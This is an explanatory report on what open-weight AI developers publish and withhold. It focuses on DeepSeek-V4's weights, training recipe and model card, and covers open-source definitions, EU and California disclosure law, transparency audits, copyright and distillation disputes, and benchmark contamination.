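# Selective disclosure in open-weight AI releases: what developers publish, what they withhold, and the effects

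## What an open-weight release contains and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that predicts text. It calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and the largest models now have more than a trillion of them. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers make open-weight releases, which let anyone download the weights, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for governments, reports that more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

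A model's weights are the end product of a long development process, and a developer can decide separately whether to publish the materials from each stage. Selective disclosure means publishing some of these materials and withholding others.

### From raw text to a running model

Developers start by gathering web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. They filter out low-quality material and decide how much of each kind of text to use. They also choose the architecture, the structure of calculations that uses the weights.

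Pretraining comes next. The weights start as random numbers. Software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Each adjustment is called a step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of them. The optimiser is the rule that calculates the adjustments from the model's errors, and the learning rate sets how big they are. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not lose the whole run.

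Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that can use tools such as a web browser. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. They may also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The training recipe consists of the data mixture, the training stages and their order, and the objectives and settings for each stage.

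Running the finished model for users requires additional software, called the serving stack. It ranges from low-level routines for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, to the programs that schedule users' requests.

### What each part lets an outsider do

An outsider can run a model with its post-trained weights, a description of its architecture and a fairly short program to load the weights. On 24 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released preview versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By the end of the month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was running Pro on cloud GPUs. Its staff first checked their setup by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests, a set of hard science questions, and matched DeepSeek's result. They then ran tests they had chosen themselves, two of which used non-public questions. DeepSeek had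 estimated that its model was roughly 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models in reasoning, while CAISI estimated a lag of about 8 months across five fields. CAISI could have used DeepSeek's paid service instead, but the non-public questions would then have passed through the developer's servers.

In August, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4 Pro with an official version, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives the size of its weights as 893 gigabytes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. That is far more than any single GPU can hold, so the model is expensive to run.

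Weights also let outsiders adapt a model. NVIDIA has published a copy of the August version that stores the weights in a more compact number format. The training toolkit Twinkle now supports further post-training of V4, according to a notice headed *DeepSeek Training Support*. Base weights are especially useful for this because a company that wants an assistant with different habits can start with the model as it was before DeepSeek's own post-training.

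What outsiders can inspect depends on which parts are public. With the weights, they can examine every calculation inside the model, but not the text it was trained on. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lists questions that researchers can answer only with the training data: whether it already included the answers to a benchmark, how much of the model's output is regurgitated, and what instructions relevant to bioweapons it contained. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining would let researchers see when an ability first appeared.

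Rebuilding a model requires more than any other use of it. To retrain the model, with or without a change (Marcus's example is leaving out everything from Reddit), an outsider needs the data, the training code, the rest of the recipe and a great deal of computing power. A fully open release supplies all of this except the computing power. It includes the weights, the training data or the means to rebuild it, the training code and usually intermediate checkpoints. An open-weight release need not include anything beyond the weights. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, classes Llama, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek as open-weight, and Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as fully open.

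### DeepSeek-V4, part by part

DeepSeek releases its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and share the model as long as they keep the licence notice. It publishes both base models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, and post-trained models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the design in great detail. The Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers, with a hidden dimension of 7,168 (how many numbers each layer takes in per token). Each layer has 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only six of them, plus one more that handles every token, so only 49 billion weights are used to process any one token. DeepSeek refers readers to its published code for running the model where the text is unclear, and to its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, for architectural details that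 the report does not repeat.

The account of pretraining is nearly as exact. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens. It names the optimisers (Muon for most of the weights, the older AdamW for the rest), prints the Muon algorithm and lists the settings of both. The learning rate rises to a peak of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, stays there for most of the run and ends at a tenth of that. Batches grow to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, which implies that the run took at least about 350,000 steps. The passages in a batch start at about 4,000 tokens and lengthen in stages to a million.

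DeepSeek also reports that the model's error sometimes spiked during training, and that its developers found two fixes but do not fully understand why they work. It leaves out a few values. It describes the starting batch size only as "a small size". It says that Flash used dense attention, in which each token can draw on all the earlier ones in its passage, for its first trillion tokens, but says only that Pro used it for longer.

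DeepSeek describes the training data in much less detail. The section on data construction has only two paragraphs. One lists web pages, mathematics, code, long documents such as scientific papers, a larger multilingual collection than before, and, for a later phase of training, material for teaching the model to act as an agent. It also mentions a filter against mass-produced and templated web pages. The other paragraph covers preparation, such as how the software packs documents together into training passages. Neither names a source or gives the share of any category, and part of the content comes from an earlier project because the collection builds on the one for DeepSeek-V3. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, a news article on the release, also notes the lack of named datasets. In the model card, a short official fact sheet, DeepSeek (2026) adds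 only that the pretraining text came from the public internet and from licensed providers.

Post-training falls in between. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then merged them into one model by distillation. The final model, the student, writes an answer, and at each token the software compares the student's probabilities with those of a specialist and moves the student closer. The quantity to minimise is

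L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(S ‖ Tᵢ)

where S stands for the student's probabilities, Tᵢ for those of specialist i, KL for a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and wᵢ for how much specialist i counts. So the method is public. But DeepSeek puts the number of specialists only at "more than ten", and *DeepSeek-V4* contains neither a full list of them, nor the values of wᵢ, nor the exercises and worked examples that trained them.

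Neither the technical report nor the model card gives the GPU-hours or cost of training, or the type and number of chips used. DeepSeek tested one piece of its GPU software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not establish which chips the model was trained on. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* first describes the model as "probably" relying on Nvidia GPUs and later states as fact that it was trained on them. Its support is a blogger's reading of the same technical report. The article also cites the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025, while the company was adapting to different chips. If that is right, the error spikes in the technical report belong to the run that worked, and a GPU-hour figure for that run alone would have understated the computing needed to make V4.

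Safety evaluations are missing too. DeepSeek tested its models on knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents, work as an agent, Chinese writing and office tasks. None of these tests measures whether the models refuse dangerous requests or how much they could help someone trying to do harm. CAISI measured Pro's skill, including on hacking exercises, and its running cost, but did not measure its safeguards.

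| Part of DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Published? | Consequence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained weights | Yes, MIT licence | Anyone with enough GPUs can run, alter and resell the models |
| Base weights | Yes, MIT licence | Others can do their own post-training from an earlier starting point |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No mention in report or model card | No way to follow how abilities developed during pretraining |
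| Architecture and layer sizes | Yes | Others can write their own software to run the models, or train a new model of the same design |
| Pretraining settings | Mostly; a few values missing | Others can copy most of the schedule and must guess the rest |
| Pretraining data | Token count and categories only | Nobody outside can rebuild the collection or search it for test questions |
| Post-training method | Yes, with the formula for merging specialists | Others can try the method on their own models |
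| Post-training data and specialists | No, apart from a few fields and "more than ten" | Nobody outside can repeat this stage as DeepSeek carried it out |
| Code for running the models | Yes, along with some of the GPU software | Outsiders have a working reference to start from |
| Training code | Description in prose; no link to the full framework | Others must write or assemble their own |
| Training hardware, GPU-hours and cost | No | Outsiders have to estimate them |
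| Safety evaluations | No | Anyone who wants results has to run the tests |

### The dispute over "open source"

DeepSeek calls its releases "open-source" in both the report and the model card, and many people object to that usage. The term comes from ordinary software, where programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into something a machine can run. Anyone with the source can read how the program works and change it, which is why the Open Source Initiative's 1998 definition requires that the source be available. A language model has no obvious equivalent of source code. The code that runs it is fairly short and explains little of its behaviour, which comes from weights that no person wrote.

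Lambert and Marcus both count training data and code as part of a model's source, so they consider a release like DeepSeek-V4, which leaves these out, open-weight but not open source. Marcus wrote his piece after *The New York Times* called a new open-weight model from Meta "open-source", although Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, had described it as open-weight. The two differ on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Marcus counts them as truly open source, while Lambert points out that Nvidia has published a good amount of their data but not all of it, and prefers to speak of a spectrum. The OECD similarly considers "open-source AI" an imprecise term, because a developer can open or restrict the code, documentation and data to different degrees.

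A model's licence can also be a reason not to call it open source. The licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, requires certain companies above a revenue threshold to make a separate agreement, and Lambert does not accept licences with such conditions as open source. DeepSeek-V4 uses the MIT licence, which is a standard open-source licence, so the objection to calling it open source is only that the data and training code are missing.

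DeepSeek disclosed most of the exact algorithms and parameters it used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4. Marcus therefore goes too far on one point, his claim that developers of open-weight models do not reveal the exact algorithms and parameters they used in training. A company with enough chips could write its own training software and train the same architecture on its own text, following most of the same schedule. It would end up with a different model because the text would be different.

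## What developers are asked to disclose and what they disclose

Calling a model "open source" does not legally oblige a developer to publish its training recipe, although the term has a published definition for AI. Laws in the European Union and California require some disclosure regardless of what the developer calls its model.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit behind the 1998 definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have what the Initiative calls the preferred form for making modifications, so the definition lists what a developer must release.

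The developer must release the weights under terms that the Initiative approves. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what this might include. The requirement for code is much more demanding and covers the complete source code for training and running the system, including the training settings and the programs that processed and filtered the data. For the data, the developer must give enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes a complete description of all the training data, its origin, and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to find it.

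The definition requires the same data information and code even when a developer claims only that its weights are open source. DeepSeek-V4 does not qualify because it lacks both a complete description of the data and the full training code.

The definition asks for information about the data but not the data themselves. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected to this in the week of the release. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) argues that the public cannot reproduce the process of building a model unless developers disclose and license their training sets. He says the Initiative refused to require this because no existing system could have met such a definition, and that it should have published recommendations instead. He considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but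 he is less sure what the rule should be and expects that finding an acceptable one will take at least a decade.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contains its reply. Training data are not to a model what source code is to a program, it argues, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Developers also cannot lawfully share some data, such as medical records, and a text may be in the public domain in one country but not in another. A rule that demanded everything would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The Initiative instead sorts training data into four classes:

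- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on, must be shared.
- Public data, which others can inspect while it stays online, must be listed with its location.
- Obtainable data, which others can get or buy, must be listed in the same way.
- Unshareable data, such as patient records, needs a description so detailed that a hospital could build a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

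This reply sets a stricter standard than the definition it defends, which asks only for a list of the publicly available data. A developer could comply with a file of links. Links stop working, as the Initiative concedes, and a list of web pages crawled two years ago will not bring back the same text. Kühn's objection is therefore strongest for models trained on large web collections, as most language models are, and much weaker for something like a medical model.

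Most developers of open-weight models do not provide the description either, so the disagreement hardly matters for their releases. Before the definition was released, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The Initiative does not treat these results as certification, and it reviews only licences, not models. As Kühn points out, it also never obtained a trademark on "open source", so it cannot stop anyone from using the term. Many developers now use an approved licence without meeting the definition's other requirements. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey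 have approved licences, but adds that this does not mean the models meet the AI definition.

### The EU's duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act legally binds any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including a foreign company that only offers a download. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The main duties are in Article 53.

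| Duty | Who gets the information | Does an exempt open-source model still owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation of capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own products | No |
| A policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs by rights holders | No recipient specified | Yes |
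| A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | The public | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The Commission adds that the licence must allow this "without monetisation", which could exclude licences that charge large commercial users. An exempt provider from outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there.

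The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models provide. That reasoning holds for the architecture, which anyone can read from a release, but not for the training process, computing resources or energy use, which the weights do not reveal. The exemption frees providers from documenting these details, and its conditions do not require providers to publish them. For data, the only remaining requirement is the public summary.

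The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls strikingly close to the line. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six operations per active weight per token, which for this model gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

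That is 3% below the threshold, but the rule of thumb leaves out part of the attention calculation and all of post-training, so the true total may well be above 10²⁵. DeepSeek would then have to provide the full documentation, assess risks, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Without a compute figure from DeepSeek, outsiders cannot tell which set of duties applies.

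An amending law of July 2026 changed much of the Act but not these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skips Article 53, going from amendments to Article 50 to one in a paragraph of Article 56 on codes of practice. The European Commission's *Article 53* page marks every change made by the amending law and shows none. The changes companies were waiting for concerned other matters. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

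The disclosure duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026, so it does not get this extra time. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

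### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve points, including the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It has exemptions for security, aviation and national defence, but none for open-weight releases.

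California's AB 2013 also covers more companies that modify existing models than the EU's rules do. It can apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model if the result works materially differently. The European Commission normally treats such a company as a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training, and then asks it to document only its own changes.

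Both laws require only a summary of the training data, and a summary can comply while identifying very little of that data. An outsider could not rebuild a training set from the disclosures either law requires.

### DeepSeek-V4's model card beside the EU's form

The EU has a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a form on which providers can record everything they need for the two documentation duties. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the form's opening headings as "General information", "Model properties", "Methods of distribution and licenses" and "Use". DeepSeek's model card opens with the same four headings, in the same order and almost the same words. Whoever drafted the card very likely consulted the form.

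The form then covers the training process and, as The Decoder reported when the code came out, data sources and energy consumption. DeepSeek's card has only one more heading, "Model data", and no section on how the company trained the model, on computing resources or on energy.

Smaller differences appear under the shared headings. The form's first section includes a field for "model authenticity", according to Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, but DeepSeek's first section does not. DeepSeek's entry for "model dependencies", meaning any earlier models from which this one derives, is "N/A", which could mean that there are none or that the company considered the question irrelevant.

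Under "Model data", DeepSeek divides its pretraining text into public and licensed data and says little more about either. It collects and filters the public text by unspecified "technical methods" and gets the licensed datasets under signed agreements. This description would fit nearly any large language model. DeepSeek names no website, dataset or supplier and does not say how much text came from each category. The company says it strictly complies with intellectual property law, but the card does not explain how its crawler treats sites that have opted out.

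The card is more specific about people's data. DeepSeek does not intentionally collect personal information for pretraining and tries to screen out any it collects by accident. For post-training, its research team produces question-and-answer pairs, "with a small portion potentially based on user input" after anonymisation, so some users' conversations with DeepSeek may have shaped the model.

The missing sections do not show that DeepSeek broke any rule. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for its intended reader and explains that providers should give companies building on the model their items without being asked, but give regulators theirs only on request. DeepSeek's five headings closely match the material for companies, which covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and the type and origin of the data. An exempt provider would not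 have to provide even that. If V4 is not exempt, DeepSeek may have given the AI Office a full account of its training and compute, which the Office would have to keep confidential. The law can therefore work as intended and still leave researchers no better informed. The public summary of training content is a separate duty, and the two categories in the card would make a very thin summary.

### How disclosure changes from one release to the next

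Judging whether developers in general are becoming more or less forthcoming requires more than one model card. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, October 2026) audits 41 releases from 17 model families. It assesses pretraining only, using 24 yes-or-no indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard of AI companies. Seven indicators cover where the data came from, three how the developer processed them, and five their properties, such as size and mix of languages. Four cover computing, and three cover training stages, objectives and code. One of the remaining two covers whether the base model derives from another model, and the other covers contamination, the extent to which the training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate the model.

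The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average. The 14 that the authors class as "open source/reproducible", which largely corresponds to fully open, averaged 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest fully open score was 14. Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 model, had the highest score overall, at 18.

The authors acknowledge that some of that gap comes from how they grouped the releases. They sorted releases by access to training code and data, then awarded points for both. All 14 fully open releases got those two points and none of the others did. Four more indicators concern user data and licensed data, and a developer can get credit on them by stating explicitly that it used none. Nearly every fully open release scored on these, compared with one or two of the 27 open-weight releases. Together these six indicators account for just over half of the difference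 between the averages. A developer that trains only on public datasets gets most of these points easily, so the gap exaggerates how much more effort such developers put into documentation.

Developers stated the data size for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but they explained how they acquired the data for only five and named the main public datasets for only one. None of these releases had an adequate breakdown of the data by subject area or type of source. Among the fully open releases, none met the requirement on languages, and only three met the one on subject areas. Anyone could work out many of the missing figures from the published data, but the developers had not done so.

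Yes-or-no scoring hides a good deal of partial disclosure. Meta reported that it pretrained Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations but got no point for compute because it did not explain how it measured or estimated the figure. It published the shares of general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text in its training data, but the auditors found those categories too broad. It also searched that data for test questions and reported the results for key benchmarks, but got no point because the indicator requires results for every evaluation. None of the 41 releases met that requirement. None got credit for giving an outside party access to its data either, although several of the fully open ones used datasets that anyone can download. A public download link does not satisfy the indicator, which requires the developer to name an independent party with direct access.

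The authors then compared each release with the next one in its family, for the ten families with more than one entry.

| Family | Scores out of 24, in order of release | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 | −2 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 | −4 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 0 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 | −2 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | −3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 | +2 |
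| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 | +2 |
| K2 | 17, 15 | −2 |
| Marin | 16, 16 | 0 |

Scores fell in 11 of the 24 successive comparisons, rose in six and did not change in seven. Developers lost credit for 38 items and gained it for 28, a modest net loss of ten points in this sample.

Llama's total score does not show that Meta stopped naming its data sources after Llama 1. The Llama 1 paper lists seven sources with their shares: 67% from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages; 15% from C4, a cleaned collection drawn from that archive; and smaller amounts from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, Meta described only a new mix of publicly available sources and no longer explained how it processed them. For Llama 3.1, Meta again described its data processing and training hardware, and the total score recovered from 6 to 8, but Meta still did not name its sources. Points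 for data acquisition fell from two to one to zero over the three releases, as one would expect if copyright suits had made naming sources risky.

OLMo's disclosures also changed, although its total stayed at 17. With OLMo 3, its developers gained credit for explaining their web crawling (the only release of the 41 to do so), for breaking down the training data by subject area and for disclosing hardware. They lost credit for total compute, the compute provider and dependence on earlier models. Researchers therefore have more information about the training data than they had for OLMo 2, but less for estimating carbon emissions.

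DeepSeek's decline is the steadiest. The company lost two points for data processing with V3 and gained one for hardware, then lost the hardware point with V3.2. V4-Flash, the only V4 model in the audit, keeps three points, for data size, training stages and training objectives. The technical report also gives the optimiser's algorithm and the learning rates, but none of the 24 indicators covers architecture or settings of this kind. The score of 3 therefore reflects DeepSeek's disclosures about data and hardware fairly well but understates its openness about method.

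The last of those lost points is also doubtful. V4-Flash got no credit for model dependencies, but a developer can earn that point by stating that there are none. If "N/A" on the model card means there are none, V4-Flash should have 4 points, and the overall count becomes ten falls, six rises and eight unchanged.

There are other reasons to treat small differences with caution. A language model, GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed the scores. Both authors then checked every decision, but the second worked from the existing records instead of scoring the releases again, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree. Some releases also differ in kind from earlier ones in their family. The last Phi entry is a small multimodal model, and Falcon Mamba has a different architecture from the models before it. The authors gave credit for whatever was available in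 2026, so developers of older models had more time to add documentation, which would exaggerate a decline. They carried information forward from an earlier release only where the developer had stated that it still applied. A lost point therefore means that readers can no longer be sure the information applies, but it does not prove that the developer decided to hide something. For this reason, the authors recommend that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still hold, which would take very little effort.

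### Why the same model ranks differently on different scales

The scorecard that supplied the audit's indicators gives similar results for companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources behind the company's flagship model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. The average was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, but Meta's loss of 29 points and Mistral's of 37 are too large for those changes alone to explain. The team also notes that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, such as AI21 Labs with its training compute.

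Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and whose flagship the index does not count as open, scored about 73, judging from the published averages. A company with a closed model can easily outscore one with an open model because releasing the weights counts directly for only one of the 100 indicators, while many others cover matters such as usage statistics, policies and reports of misuse.

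By contrast, the *Openness Index Methodology* of the testing company Artificial Analysis allots six of its 18 points to the weights and their licence, six to the data and their licence, and six to the method and the training code. A developer can therefore get a third of the points by releasing downloadable weights under a permissive licence, without documenting anything. DeepSeek-V4 would get all six of those points if the index treats the MIT licence's notice requirement as trivial. It would get none or one for data, two or three for describing its method, and none or one for code. Its total would be 8 to 11 points, or roughly 44 to 61 on the index's final scale of 100. The audit's 3 out of 24 for V4-Flash would be 12.5 on the same scale.

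Artificial Analysis gives a closed model at most 7 of 18 points if its developer shares no data or training code, so it would place DeepSeek-V4 above a model like Writer's. Wan and colleagues placed Writer far above DeepSeek. The Artificial Analysis ranking is more useful to a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, while Wan and colleagues' ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know how a developer treats its data workers and users.

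Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the harshest assessment, in a table that marks what sixteen notable open releases provide as "yes", "partial / gated" or "no". None comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. This result depends heavily on which releases Mozilla chose. Volunteers who tested the definition had already found several models that pass, and Mozilla's own foreword praises a Swiss public model released with its weights, data and training code. The table is best read as a finding about prominent releases. The ten criteria printed beneath it come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which covers source code and licences but does not mention training data. A reader who used them as a checklist would pass models that the AI definition rejects.

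A pass-or-fail test also hides differences that a score would show. Llama 1, with seven named sources, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with none, would both fail the Initiative's definition, although their audit scores differ by seven points. Assessors can disagree even about the same requirement, as they did with Falcon. The Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass with only a change of licence, which implies they found its data information and code sufficient. Ul Islam and Zaman, however, classed every Falcon release as open-weight and gave none credit for replicable data or training code.

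## Withheld training data and its effect on research results

DeepSeek gave exact settings for DeepSeek-V4's optimisers but only two vague paragraphs on its data. Most developers of open-weight models are similarly more specific about training methods than about data, and they rarely say why. Copyright, privacy, the cost of preparing data, competition and training on the outputs of rivals' models could each explain it. Only some of these reasons would prevent a developer from publishing a list of sources, or the share of each kind of text, while keeping the text itself private.

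### Copyright

Meta's paper on Llama 1 listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the model's training data. A group of authors sued the company in July 2023, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and cited the paper in their complaint. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 without naming any of its data sources. It had probably decided what to disclose before the authors sued, but other copyright suits against AI companies were already under way.

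US copyright law sets damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a company that copied 500,000 registered books could in theory owe $75 billion. Developers mostly rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Trial judges have disagreed about how much copying it permits.

| Case | What the developer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copied summaries of legal rulings to build a competing research tool | February 2025: the judge rejected the fair-use defence, and Ross appealed |
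| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trained on books, some bought and scanned, others downloaded from pirate libraries | June 2025: the judge ruled that the training was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. September 2025: Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the judge gave preliminary approval |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Trained Llama on books from pirate libraries | June 2025: Meta won on the training claim because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their sales |
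| *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* | Trained on news articles | Filed December 2023. Spring 2025: the judge let the main claims proceed |

The judge had already accepted Anthropic's training on the books, so its settlement paid for how it had obtained them. Naming a pirate library as a source is therefore much riskier than naming Wikipedia. Withholding the sources makes a suit harder to start but offers less protection once it has begun, because a court can order the developer to hand over its records. Publishing percentages is safer still, because no author can sue over the statement that a fifth of the tokens were code. Meta published broad shares of this kind for Llama 3.1 while the authors' case was pending.

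### Privacy, cost and competition

Privacy is a good reason not to publish the training text. A web crawl collects names, addresses and old forum posts, and a public copy would keep them in circulation after people had deleted the originals. A list of the websites crawled would reveal almost none of this information, and the percentage of text from each source would reveal none of it.

Preparing training data is expensive, and a developer that publishes its data lets competitors skip the work. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model with three billion weights that the chipmaker AMD pretrained on about 4.1 trillion tokens. AMD made only 28.5 million of those tokens itself, less than a thousandth of one per cent, and took the rest from collections that others had published. Companies regard data as a competitive matter. In August 2026, for example, Mark Zuckerberg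 complained that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

Developers have a competitive reason to keep the finished training dataset private, and perhaps also the exact proportions of its sources, because a rival could copy those proportions without running the experiments used to choose them. But competition hardly justifies hiding that the sources include GitHub and Common Crawl, which most competitors already use.

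Copyright can explain why a developer doesn't name particular sources, and competition can explain why it doesn't give precise proportions. Despite both concerns, a developer can still publish rough shares, which DeepSeek did not do for V4. It can also search its own data for test questions and report what it finds, as Meta did for key benchmarks with Llama 3.1.

### The dispute over distillation

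OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a developer that had done this would have one more reason not to disclose its sources. In September 2026 the US government accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and other Chinese companies of training on competitors' outputs. An advisory from its cyber defence agency described "industrial-scale knowledge distillation campaigns", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

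China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's distillation claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had itself accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

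The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Meta distilled its small Muse Glimmer models from its own larger Muse Spark, and AMD says it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to produce maths exercises for Instella. But the American complaint is about taking outputs without permission and on a huge scale. Defending distillation in general does not answer that complaint, so the ministry's only answer to it is its flat denial.

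In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its reasoning model R1. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote in the paper that the training data for R1's base model could have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, but only unintentionally. That is plausible, since people post chatbot answers on the web and crawlers collect them. The statement doesn't cover models that DeepSeek trained later, but V4's data collection builds on the older one and so probably contains some of the same text.

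Records from both sides could settle whether a Chinese developer trained its model on answers from American companies' models. The American companies' logs could show how many prompts came from suspicious accounts and whether those accounts trace back to the developer. They could not show whether the developer trained on the answers or only used them to compare models. To establish that, an auditor whom both sides accept would have to search the developer's post-training data for the logged answers. An American company could also plant rare, harmless phrases in its answers to suspicious accounts and later check whether the downloadable model had learned them. A model calling itself ChatGPT is much weaker evidence, because it could have learned this from ordinary web text.

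### How leaked test questions inflate a score

Withheld data also affects researchers who have no part in these disputes. They measure models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. If a model met the questions during training, its score partly measures memory. Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked, and that the model answers a fraction m of the leaked questions and a fraction a of the others correctly. Then

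score = (1 − c) · a + c · m

Suppose 100 of a test's 500 questions leaked into a model's training data. The model correctly answers 200 of the 400 new questions and 95 of the leaked ones, so it scores 295 out of 500, or 59%. Its accuracy on new questions is 50%, so the leak added nine points. An uncontaminated model that scores 55% would rank below it.

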